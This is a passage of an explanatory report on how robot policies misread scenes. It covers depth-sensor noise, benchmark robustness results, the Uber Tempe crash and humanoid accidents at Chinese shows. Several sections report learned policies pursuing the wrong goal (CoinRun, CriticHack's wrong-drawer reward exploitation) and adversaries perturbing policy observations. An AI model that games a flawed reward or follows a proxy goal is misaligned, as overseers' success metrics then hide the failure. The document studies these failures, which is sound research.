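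In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a standard planning system plotted a drone's route through a glass door, but the researchers didn't let the drone fly it. These systems use maps and planning programs rather than learned policies, but a learned policy would receive the same wrong distances. Guo and colleagues combined laser and camera data and recovered 85% of the glass in nine building-scale scenes. They also warn of the opposite error, in which a robot maps a pane in the wrong place and treats an open route as blocked.

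Sun, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See That*, measured how the quality of simulated sensors affects a walking humanoid. They trained controllers with different kinds of artificial depth noise, then tested them in simulation on stairs, gaps and platforms, using another network to make the depth images resemble those from a real camera. A controller trained with simple random noise succeeded 43.0% of the time, one trained with the usual randomisation 62.0%, and one trained with a detailed imitation of the sensor 98.9%.

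The most useful part of that imitation simulates a stereo camera. The simulator renders the scene from two viewpoints and keeps a distance measurement only where the two views agree to within 5–20%. Elsewhere it leaves a gap in the depth image, as a real camera does at the edges of objects and on surfaces without texture. Without this step, success fell to 90.4%.

Cruder methods can help too. In *VisualMimic* (2025), a G1 was unstable until its training included random blank rectangles, each covering up to a quarter of the depth image. *CReF* (2026) reports stable walking despite large holes in the depth data caused by strong reflections, but says such faults may still affect how the robot moves.

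### How well do humanoids walk by sight?

Humanoids trained this way now cross difficult ground in most trials. *STEP* (2026) tested stairs, a platform, a gap and stepping stones. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested stairs, a gap, stepping stones and a narrow beam. Both used a single depth camera.

| Work | Robot | Successful trials | Failures |
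|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A full-sized humanoid | 88 of 90 | Two going down outdoor stairs |
| *STEP* | Noetix E1 | 98 of 100 | Two at a 70 cm gap |
| Liu and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 37 of 40 | One each on stairs, a gap and a beam |

Sun and colleagues give two reasons why going down is harder. Gravity turns a small mistake into forward momentum that the robot can't stop, and the edge of the current step hides part of the next foothold, where the depth errors are worst. Both reasons are plausible, but with 15 trials each way, two failures could also be due to chance.

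The high success rates apply to a handful of staircases and gaps. Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether their companies' best-known humanoids could manage any stairs or doorway. Hurst answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma said the problem wasn't totally solved. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) shows that performance can drop on steps outside the training range. A vision-based controller trained on steps 12 to 16 cm high succeeded 97.2% of the time on 12 cm steps, but only 69.4% on 22 cm steps. The success rate of a version that also received an explicit estimate of the stairs' dimensions fell less, from 99.7% to 82.7%.

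A moving person is a harder test than a staircase. Ren and colleagues gave a G1 a height map built from laser readings, and the robot avoided a person who was standing still. But the map takes time to update, and when a person approached at high speed, the robot didn't register them and the two collided. The stockroom worker could cause the same problem by standing up.

Bad perception can also be worse than none. In simulation, the vision-based policy reached 73.6% of its goals with a clean map and 48.7% with a completely scrambled one, while a "blind" policy using only proprioception reached 83.8%. The course was unusually hard for the vision policy because its map extended only 5 cm beyond the width of the gaps. The blind policy also made unwanted contact in 2.6% of its steps, compared with 1.4% for the vision policy with a clean map.

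### Learning the wrong goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even with good sensors and a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In goal misgeneralisation, as they call this, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Policies that learn from demonstrations pick up similar shortcuts.

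Another of their experiments is closer to an ambiguous scene. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Looking for either the colour or the shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the agent had no way to learn which mattered. In the same way, if everyone in a simulator stands upright and walks about, a penalty for touching people might teach a humanoid to avoid only tall, moving shapes, and it might then fail to avoid a worker who is crouching and still.

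More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found the problem after randomised training in simple grid worlds. Ordinary training maximises the average return, so the rare levels that distinguish the two goals have little effect on training, and the same is true of rare hazards. The paper proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is how far the policy's return in a level falls short of the best possible. A rare level then counts as much as a common one. This made agents more robust, though training didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

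A related failure has occurred on a real robot arm. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images. They then ran the policies on the arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training:

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening a wrong drawer |
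|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Reward from Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Reward from the simulator's own record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The reward itself was wrong, so this isn't strictly goal misgeneralisation. Robometer barely distinguished success from opening the wrong drawer, although it was good at separating success from failures in general. An engineer who checked only its overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed the problem.

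Luo and colleagues explain why both outcomes increased. Under a common form of this training, the best policy's frequency for each outcome is the original frequency multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that all the frequencies add up to one. β controls how far training may move the policy. Suppose that success and the wrong drawer each start at 10% and score 0.9 and 0.8, while other failures start at 80% and score 0.1. With β = 0.5, success rises to 29% and the wrong drawer to 24%. Both become more frequent as the low-scoring failures become less frequent, even though success scores higher than the wrong drawer.

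To correct this, they redrew the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that opening a wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. With this reward, the success rate was 18.3% and wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8%.

### Small disturbances at the wrong moment

A policy can also learn the right goal and still fail because of a small error in its observations. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary changes what the policy observes, within a small permitted range, but leaves the world unchanged. The policy therefore chooses an action for a situation slightly different from the real one.

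They tested a simulated humanoid whose observations were 376 readings of its physical state, with no images. The table shows its average return under random noise and under the most damaging of five kinds of disturbance, all limited to the same size:

| Training | No disturbance | Random noise | Most damaging disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| With attacks during half of the steps | 234 | 240 | 98 |
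| With a penalty for changing the action | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random noise did not harm the ordinary policy, so a test using only random noise would have missed its weakness. Simply attacking the policy during training ruined it. The most successful method penalised the policy for changing its action when its observation changed slightly.

A mathematical result motivates the penalty. The return lost to the worst disturbance can be no more than α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, where

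α = 2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward in absolute value

With γ = 0.99, α is almost 20,000 times the largest reward, so the result is far too loose to guarantee safety. The penalty could also make the robot less safe in an ambiguous scene, because a worker's hand may change only a few pixels, and a policy that has learned to ignore small changes might ignore the hand.

A robot's observations can go wrong at a bad moment even when nobody is attacking it. Depth errors on stairs cluster around the next foothold, a pattern that random noise rarely reproduces. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to choose when to disturb a simulated G1. The network did not disturb the robot on flat ground, but did so when the robot was about to climb stairs. After training against this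 network, a real G1 climbed stairs in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 45% after ordinary randomised training. On slopes, its success rose from 55% to 90%. The network disturbed the robot's movements and motor strength as well as its observations, so better handling of faulty perception explains only part of the gain.

### How practice can make a robot more robust

Despite these problems, reinforcement learning can produce more robust policies than imitation alone. A robot trained only by imitation may make a small error, reach a position that no demonstration covered, and then make a larger error. Reinforcement learning lets it practise from the positions its own errors lead to. *VLA-RFT* (2025) reports that fewer than 400 steps of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, in a simulator learned from real data, were enough to beat strong policies trained only by imitation. *Leveraging Offline Supervision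 for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that reinforcement learning helps VLAs cope with unfamiliar instructions and movements, though training takes far more resources.

Rayyan and colleagues found that imitation learning levelled off at low performance however many demonstrations they added. The demonstrations came from a program that knew exactly where the object was and which phase of the task it was in, such as reaching or lifting. The policy had only camera images and proprioception, so it had to infer when to switch phases. Reinforcement learning rewarded whatever worked with the information the policy had, and performance rose above the level imitation had reached. The final policy succeeded in 73.3% of trials on a real G1 in unfamiliar scenes.

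Memory helps a robot handle what is no longer in the camera's view. Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict upcoming depth images and body readings, and fed its memory to the walking policy. In simulation, success rose from zero to between 92% and 97% on gaps, stepping stones and beams. Some of the gain may come from the extra training in prediction rather than from memory. In the same comparison, *CReF*, which also has memory, succeeded on only 57.3% of gaps.

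A robot can also practise walking without sight. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot this way, sometimes hiding the terrain information so that the policy also learned to walk by proprioception. Another network scores how reliable the depth image is and blocks it when the score falls below 0.5. It readmits the image only at 0.8 or above, so that the robot doesn't keep switching. In simulation, with severely corrupted images, the robot crossed ordinary terrain such as slopes and stairs in 95–100% of trials. It always failed without the practice at walking blind. With that practice but no reliability estimate, it succeeded in 73–96% of trials, so most of the benefit came from learning to walk blind.

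Humanoids can do this to some extent. In *STEP*, the robot walked backwards up and down stairs that its camera couldn't see, and succeeded in all 20 trials. But a robot can feel a gap only by stepping into it. In *CAP* (2026), covering a G1's camera removed the cues the robot needed to anticipate gaps and platform edges. In one run, the robot climbed stairs with the camera covered but crossed the gap only after it could see again.

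A robot must detect a person before touching them, just as it must detect a gap before stepping into it. Ren and colleagues built a controller that switches to blind walking when its vision fails, and it reached 84.8% of its goals even with a scrambled map. But the controller uses only proprioception to decide when to switch, so it reacts to an unseen obstacle only after hitting it. That may be soon enough to recover from tripping over a hurdle, but it is too late to protect a worker in the robot's path.

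## Which accidents came from misreading a scene?

Only one accident in this section, involving a car, has a public investigation that shows step by step how the machine misread what was in front of it. Most of the humanoid accidents happened at shows in China, where an operator often steers the robot by remote control or starts a fixed routine. A robot that runs through a kung-fu routine without checking for people can't misread the scene, because it isn't using perception to guide its movements. Better perception models won't help until someone connects them to the routine, so a barrier would help sooner.

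### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, obtained the car's data and reconstructed the last seconds. The car carried a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. It first detected the woman from more than 100 metres away, and then kept changing its classification of her:

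| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
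| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object with no known movement. When the class briefly stayed the same, the software wrongly predicted that she would travel along the traffic lane, as cars and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that she would cross, it would have had to keep detecting her as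 a pedestrian and measure her speed.

In Endsley's terms, the car perceived the woman early enough to stop but failed to understand what she was or anticipate where she was going. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. The software's braking limits imply a stopping distance of about 42 metres from that speed. The car did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 22 metres away.

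Even when the software mislabeled the woman, it still detected something on the road. If it had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted that she would enter the car's lane, even without identifying her. Uber made this change after the crash. A stockroom robot could apply the same principle by keeping its distance from a brown shape that has moved since the last frame, whether the current label is "carton" or "man".

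Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The software used that second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over, but it didn't alert her until the second had passed. The software was not designed to brake hard to soften a collision that braking could no longer prevent. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

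The NTSB named the operator, rather than the misclassification, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. That verdict is reasonable for a test car whose developers expected it to make mistakes. But a humanoid working without a supervisor has no one to catch its mistakes, so the same misreading would matter more.

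The labels in the NTSB's timeline came from radar and lidar, although the system also used its cameras to classify objects. The crash therefore isn't evidence about vision transformers.

### The Waymo suspension

Driverless cars still drive into places that a person would recognise as closed to traffic. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because such zones contain workers and equipment. Waymo says that nobody was hurt. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a separate incident in which a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding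 back traffic.

The department has established what the cars did, but the public accounts don't explain why. A car might fail to detect the cones, or detect them but treat the gap between two cones as an open lane. It might also recognise the closure and still choose a bad route. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective steps by Waymo, so those steps didn't cover every closure.

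### The industrial arm in South Korea

In November 2023, an industrial robot arm killed a robotics company's employee at a produce centre in South Gyeongsang province. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death*, citing the news agency Yonhap, reported that the arm was moving boxes of peppers onto pallets when it picked him up and crushed him against the conveyor belt. The newspaper wrote that the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of vegetables.

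Other explanations fit the same facts. The man was there to check the arm's sensor before a test run, which he had postponed by two days because of trouble with that sensor. A faulty sensor could have signalled a box where there was none. Some sensors detect only that something has arrived at the pick-up point, so even a working one would respond to a man and a box in the same way. The arm would then have no image of him to misread.

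A third possibility is that the arm still had power while he worked within its reach, which would be a failure of procedure. The Independent cites a study that counted at least 41 deaths from industrial robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and found that many of the robots that struck people were undergoing maintenance. The newspaper published its story within days of the death, too early to establish which explanation is right, and didn't specify whether the sensor was a camera.

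### Humanoids at shows

The best-known humanoid incident was filmed in February 2025, when an H1 robot made by the Chinese company Unitree lurched at spectators behind a crowd barrier. Sources disagree about where and when it happened. OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* puts it in Tianjin on 6 February, and Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) puts it there on 9 February. Black Dot Research's fact-check *Does this video show an AI humanoid robot attacking* (2025) traces the clip to a lantern festival on 15 February in Taishan, at the other end of the country, partly by matching the guards' uniforms. It adds that clearer footage shows no contact with anyone.

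Sources disagree about the cause as well as the date. OODA Loop reports that Unitree blamed a program setting or a sensor error, but Black Dot Research found no explanation from the company or the organisers. According to The Express Tribune's *AI robot attacks' participant at Chinese festival* (2025), the organisers called the incident "a simple robot failure". Some Chinese commenters thought the robot had tripped over the protruding base of the barrier. In ScienceAlert, the researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska point out that a user controls the H1 with a handheld joystick, and they reject the idea that AI was the problem. If the robot did trip, it was probably the operator who overlooked the base.

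The worst injury happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, when a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and she lost four milk teeth. *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (紫牛新闻, 2026) reports the account of her mother, who watched the museum's recording. She said the robot, operated by a member of staff, approached a ring of kindergarten children, took two steps forward and swung its leg while the girl stood still. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls.

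Local officials also blamed staff for misjudging the distance, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), and said the robot was rehearsing for an exhibit that hadn't opened yet. An automatic check for people within reach of the robot's leg might have prevented the kick, but neither report mentions one.

On 1 June 2026, a robot kicked a boy in the stomach at a botanical garden in Ürümqi, Xinjiang. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which weighs over 30 kilograms, and thinks the boy simply stood in the way of a programmed kung-fu sequence. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the boy wasn't seriously hurt and that his parents went to the police. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the cause as not established and notes the lack of clear barriers.

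The accident that sounds most like misperception happened in March 2026 at a shopping mall in Shaanxi province, where a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face with its arm. According to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), the robot "failed to detect the child and continued its routine". That sentence comes from an AI-generated summary, and it doesn't make clear whether the robot had a detector running. The accident was a misreading only if a detector was running and missed the child.

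The last of the five is the kick in Shaoxing on 7 September 2026, when a humanoid under test kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt, according to *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) from RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. RT reports that the developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. The sensor probably measured the robot's own movement, in which case the fault had nothing to do with reading the scene. It isn't clear who the developers were. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while La7's *Robot umanoide Unitree fuori controllo, calci volanti sfiorano l'ingegnere* calls it a Unitree robot.

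More such accidents are likely, even if robot vision improves. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) cites estimates that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. An amusement park manager told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can put on shows, and that operators don't know which precautions are enough because the industry has no common standard. His park assigns a safety officer to each show and moves the crowd back before any large movement.

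### How a misreading can hurt someone

Because so few accidents have been explained, we have to rely partly on reasoning to work out what a misreading could do. The most obvious harm is that the robot hits someone. The stockroom robot could mistake the crouching worker for cartons and walk into him, or swing the box into his head as it turns. It could also hurt him indirectly by knocking over a shelf.

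A humanoid can also fall on someone. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* reports that one collided with an elderly spectator in a Chengdu shopping mall in February 2026 and both fell, though the collision may have had nothing to do with perception. The H1 weighs 47 kilograms, according to OODA Loop. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, toppling to the floor releases about 400 joules, roughly the energy of a 10-kilogram sack dropped from four metres. A misread stair edge or a badly timed emergency stop can start such a fall.

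A robot can cause harm with hardly any force. It might let go of a mug of tea because it wrongly judges that a person has gripped the handle. It might pour boiling water where the cup was a moment ago, much as the robot arms in simulation reached for an object's old position. It could also mistake a bottle of clear cleaning fluid for water. Limiting how hard the robot can push wouldn't prevent any of these accidents, because each movement is gentle and would be appropriate if the robot's reading of the scene were correct.

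A robot can also do harm by failing to help someone. If it mistakes a person who has collapsed on the living-room floor for someone exercising, it may keep folding towels. People probably wouldn't record this as a robot accident, because the robot didn't cause the fall.

The opposite mistake is to intervene when nobody needs it. The robot might try to lift someone who is stretching, or pull an injured person upright when they should lie still. In April 2026, a dancing humanoid unexpectedly hugged a student at a university sports event in Xi'an, according to OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026). The reported cause was signal interference from drones, so this wasn't a misreading either, but a robot that misread someone as needing support might do much the same.

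Collisions and failures to help require different precautions. Stopping early usually prevents a collision, but it makes a failure to help worse. A developer who measures only collisions would therefore favour a robot that stands still while someone lies injured.

### Sorting faces by stereotype

A robot can also do harm by following an instruction that no scene could justify. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a published method for controlling a robot with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In simulation, they gave the robot blocks bearing photographs of faces and instructions such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". A photograph of a face can't show whether someone is a criminal, but the robot packed blocks anyway, and over many trials its choices varied with the race of the person pictured. In the paper's illustrated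 example, it packed a Black man's photograph first and a white man's second. The method was also less likely to recognise women and people of colour.

Looking more closely wouldn't have helped the robot, because any block it chose would have been wrong. Hundt and colleagues suggest it might stop and refuse. They point out that a robot with its emergency stop engaged would have outperformed the ones they tested, because it would never have acted on a stereotype.

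Robot models have changed a great deal since 2022, but some still use image encoders trained on captioned pictures. SigLIP 2, the encoder in GR00T N1.7, may have picked up similar associations, though an experiment on CLIP can't show whether it did. Some newer models are much better at refusing, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in Cui and colleagues' tests. But those tests measured how well models recognise danger, and a model that refuses to put a kettle next to a power strip might still pick out a "criminal" by face.

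Unequal recognition also affects physical safety. Hundt and colleagues cite earlier research in which pedestrian detectors performed worse on people with darker skin. They also mention near-collisions with a wheelchair user who travels backwards by pushing with their feet. A robot that expects people to face the way they are going could make the same mistake.

### What incident reports leave out

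The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's software recorded its classifications and predictions, and Uber handed over the data. The family in Xiangyang repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, but had received none of them when 紫牛新闻 wrote about the case nine months after the accident. The family and the company running the shows settled a few days later. Manufacturers don't always volunteer information either. In October 2026, a new Unitree robot lost part of a leg in a failed side flip at an event for the company's partners, and Unitree didn't answer questions about it, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

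Public databases can't fill the gap while they depend on the press. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Ürümqi kick draws on five media reports, and its material on the 2025 festival includes the Daily Mail story. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about incidents. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* places the festival in Tianjin and describes an attack. It also lists "recognition/object detection" among the AI system's tasks, although the robot was a type that people steer by joystick. Researchers who used that label to count perception failures would include this incident.

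Accidents can also be recorded late. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) is dated 29 August 2026, more than nine months after the girl was injured and shortly after the press covered it. If the family had settled quietly, the accident might never have been recorded.

The databases also don't show how many hours humanoids spend near people, so nobody can calculate an accident rate. Near misses would provide more data, but companies have little reason to publish them. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. In one, a car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane. The Arizona authorities had collected no safety data from the companies testing there.

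A useful report on a humanoid accident would start with who or what was controlling the robot, since a joystick, a fixed routine and a learned policy fail in different ways. For a learned policy, investigators would also need records of the sensor data and the robot's response. Even so, they might not be able to put together a timeline like the one for Tempe, because a model like the first Helix doesn't have to produce labels such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". They could instead rerun the policy with the person edited out of the camera images and check whether the robot's movement changes, but only if the manufacturer had kept the images, the joint readings and the exact version of the policy.

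## How much do robot policies degrade when what they see is disturbed?

Engineers can measure how bad images affect a policy by running it on a task under normal conditions, running it again with one thing changed, and comparing how often it succeeds. This controlled change is called a perturbation. The goal, the starting positions and the test for success stay the same, so a large difference should come from the change.

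The result is often given as relative robustness:

relative robustness = success rate with the perturbation / success rate without it

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-MOR* that OpenVLA-OFT completed 92.50% of its runs normally and 48.64% under various disturbances. Its relative robustness, the disturbed success rate divided by the normal one, is 52.6%. This ratio allows comparisons between policies that start from different levels, but it can make a weak policy look good. A policy that falls from 20% to 16% has a relative robustness of 80% but fails 84% of its disturbed runs, so readers need both success rates as well.

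### Seven policies and 22 perturbations

LIBERO-MOR, from November 2026, tests seven models with a simulated arm on the 40 tabletop tasks of LIBERO. Chen and colleagues applied 22 perturbations at three strengths, with five starting positions per task. Each model therefore completed 13,200 disturbed runs (40 × 22 × 3 × 5) and 200 normal ones, for a total of 93,800 runs across all models. Ten of the perturbations affect the camera images. The others affect the instruction, the robot's reading of its own posture, its movement commands, or the objects on the table.

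| Model | Normal success | Disturbed success | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA have the same normal score, but GR00T does almost eight points better when disturbed.

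Covering part of the image reduced success the most. When Chen and colleagues masked 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, the models kept on average only 32.7% of their normal success rate. π0.5 completed 62.0% of its runs with the smallest mask and 21.5% with the largest.

Blur affected the models very differently. This table gives success rates as the width of the blur increases:

| Model | No blur | 5 pixels | 9 pixels | 15 pixels |
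|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 53.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 56.0% | 26.5% | 2.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A walking humanoid's camera moves constantly, so motion blur is one of the more relevant perturbations for it. An engineer choosing a model by overall score would pick π0.5, which almost never succeeds under the strongest blur.

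The overall figures probably overstate the damage, though, because most of the disturbed runs seem to include a fixed drop in success that has little to do with the perturbation. TBD-VLA lost 30 points at the mildest blur and no more at stronger levels. JPEG compression too light for most people to notice cut π0.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5%. One extra object on the table lowered it to 75.5%, but five lowered it only to 93.0%.

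Chen and colleagues don't explain this drop. The disturbed runs may have had too little time for the ten long tasks. A policy that failed only those tasks would fall from 97% to about 73%, which is close to what happened. But the paper reports the same limit of 220 steps for every run, so this is a guess, and it doesn't account for the five extra objects.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark of hardware faults, found a much smaller initial loss. It changed eleven properties of the robot's set-up, such as camera position, at five strengths. Average success across eight models was 93.2% with the normal set-up, 91.4% at the mildest strength, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the strongest. Comparisons between strengths in LIBERO-MOR are therefore safer than comparisons with the normal score. A loss that is the same at every strength can't explain π0.5's fall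 from 65.0% to 0.5% as the blur widens.

### Old, missing and contradictory images

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), from September, concentrates on vision. It covers six models in about 196,000 simulated runs. Three of them are VLAs, and three are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. All of them receive images from a fixed camera facing the table and a second camera on the robot's wrist. These are the results for π0.5:

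| What the researchers changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.2% |
| Hid the target object, partly or fully | 93.4% |
| Made an object's state look ambiguous | 85.8% |
| Blacked out or scrambled the images for a short time | 82.8% |
| Made the two cameras disagree | 59.2% |
| Hid the gripper or the area of contact | 47.5% |
| Changed the starting conditions, for example by closing a container | 45.5% |
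| Removed one camera's view | 22.7% |
| Gave one camera old images | 20.5% |

In the last condition, one camera lagged, froze or replayed earlier images while the other kept a current view of the table. The policy still failed in four runs out of five.

π0.5 succeeded 79.2% of the time when its cameras showed different numbers of objects, but 52.5% of the time when they showed the target in different places. A policy can succeed without detecting a conflict over the number of objects, because the target's position stays the same, but conflicting positions give it two places to reach for.

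With one camera view missing, π0.5 succeeded 43.3% of the time using only the wrist camera and 2.2% using only the fixed camera. Part of this loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information, since the policy was trained on two normal images and the missing one was replaced with a black or duplicated image.

Learning to predict the future did not protect the world-action models when a view was missing. They succeeded 10% to 21% of the time, less often than any of the three VLAs. The researchers also gave one world-action model, LingBot-VA, a single real image and then fed it its own predictions in place of camera images. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%, and to 22.0% on the long tasks.

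*LIBERO-VPro* also includes 200 runs on a real arm, with two models and two tasks. π0.5 attempted each condition ten times:

| Condition | Successes at picking up and placing | Successes at moving an object |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed camera blacked out | 0 | 1 |
| Target hidden from the fixed camera but not the wrist camera | 3 | 0 |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 |
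| Fixed camera slightly delayed | 2 | 10 |

Each condition had only ten runs, but most of these drops are too large to be due to chance. The delay ruined one task but didn't affect moving an object, probably because moving an object takes fewer stages, so an old image has fewer chances to cause an error.

A policy's performance also depends on how often it gets new images. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight movements from each set of images, so at the usual 20 movements a second, it gets new ones every 0.4 seconds. When Cui and colleagues slowed the arm's controller to five movements a second, the gap grew to 1.6 seconds, each movement overshot, and the policy's success rate fell to 10% of normal. Allowing it four times as long to finish the task raised that to 21%. Giving it new images after every second movement raised it to 80%.

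In a pilot, Cui and colleagues also delayed every command by 0.4 seconds, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate dropped from 97% to 1%. They left this fault out of the benchmark because ordinary software can deal with it by having the arm wait until it has come to rest, then look again. That works on a table where nothing moves by itself, but a humanoid in mid-stride can't wait in the same way.

### When success means the policy wasn't looking

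Hiding the target object lowered π0.5's score by less than four points. The policy may infer the object's location from what remains visible, or it may go to a memorized location, as in the earlier experiments with swapped objects. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore treats a high score in this condition as a clue to what the policy relies on, not as robustness.

Its tests with extra objects help separate the two explanations. Adding an object that shared the target's colour, shape, category or use did little harm, and π0.5 still succeeded in 88% to 94% of runs. When the researchers moved the target and put another object in its usual place, success fell to 22.3% for π0.5 and 4.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. This suggests that the policies rely on memorized locations, which would make it easy for them to reach a hidden target in its usual place.

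The policies do use their cameras. In *LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), success fell to nearly zero when both cameras showed only black. But the policies seem to rely mostly on the part of the image around their own hand. In all six models that *LIBERO-VPro* tested, hiding the gripper hurt performance more than hiding the target.

The test closest to this report's subject has the same problem of interpretation. π0.5 succeeded 83.7% of the time when a bowl was drawn to look upright and upside down at once but its actual position in the simulator stayed normal. It succeeded 30.3% of the time when the bowl's actual position changed in plain view. With containers drawn to look both open and closed, it succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% when the container's actual state changed.

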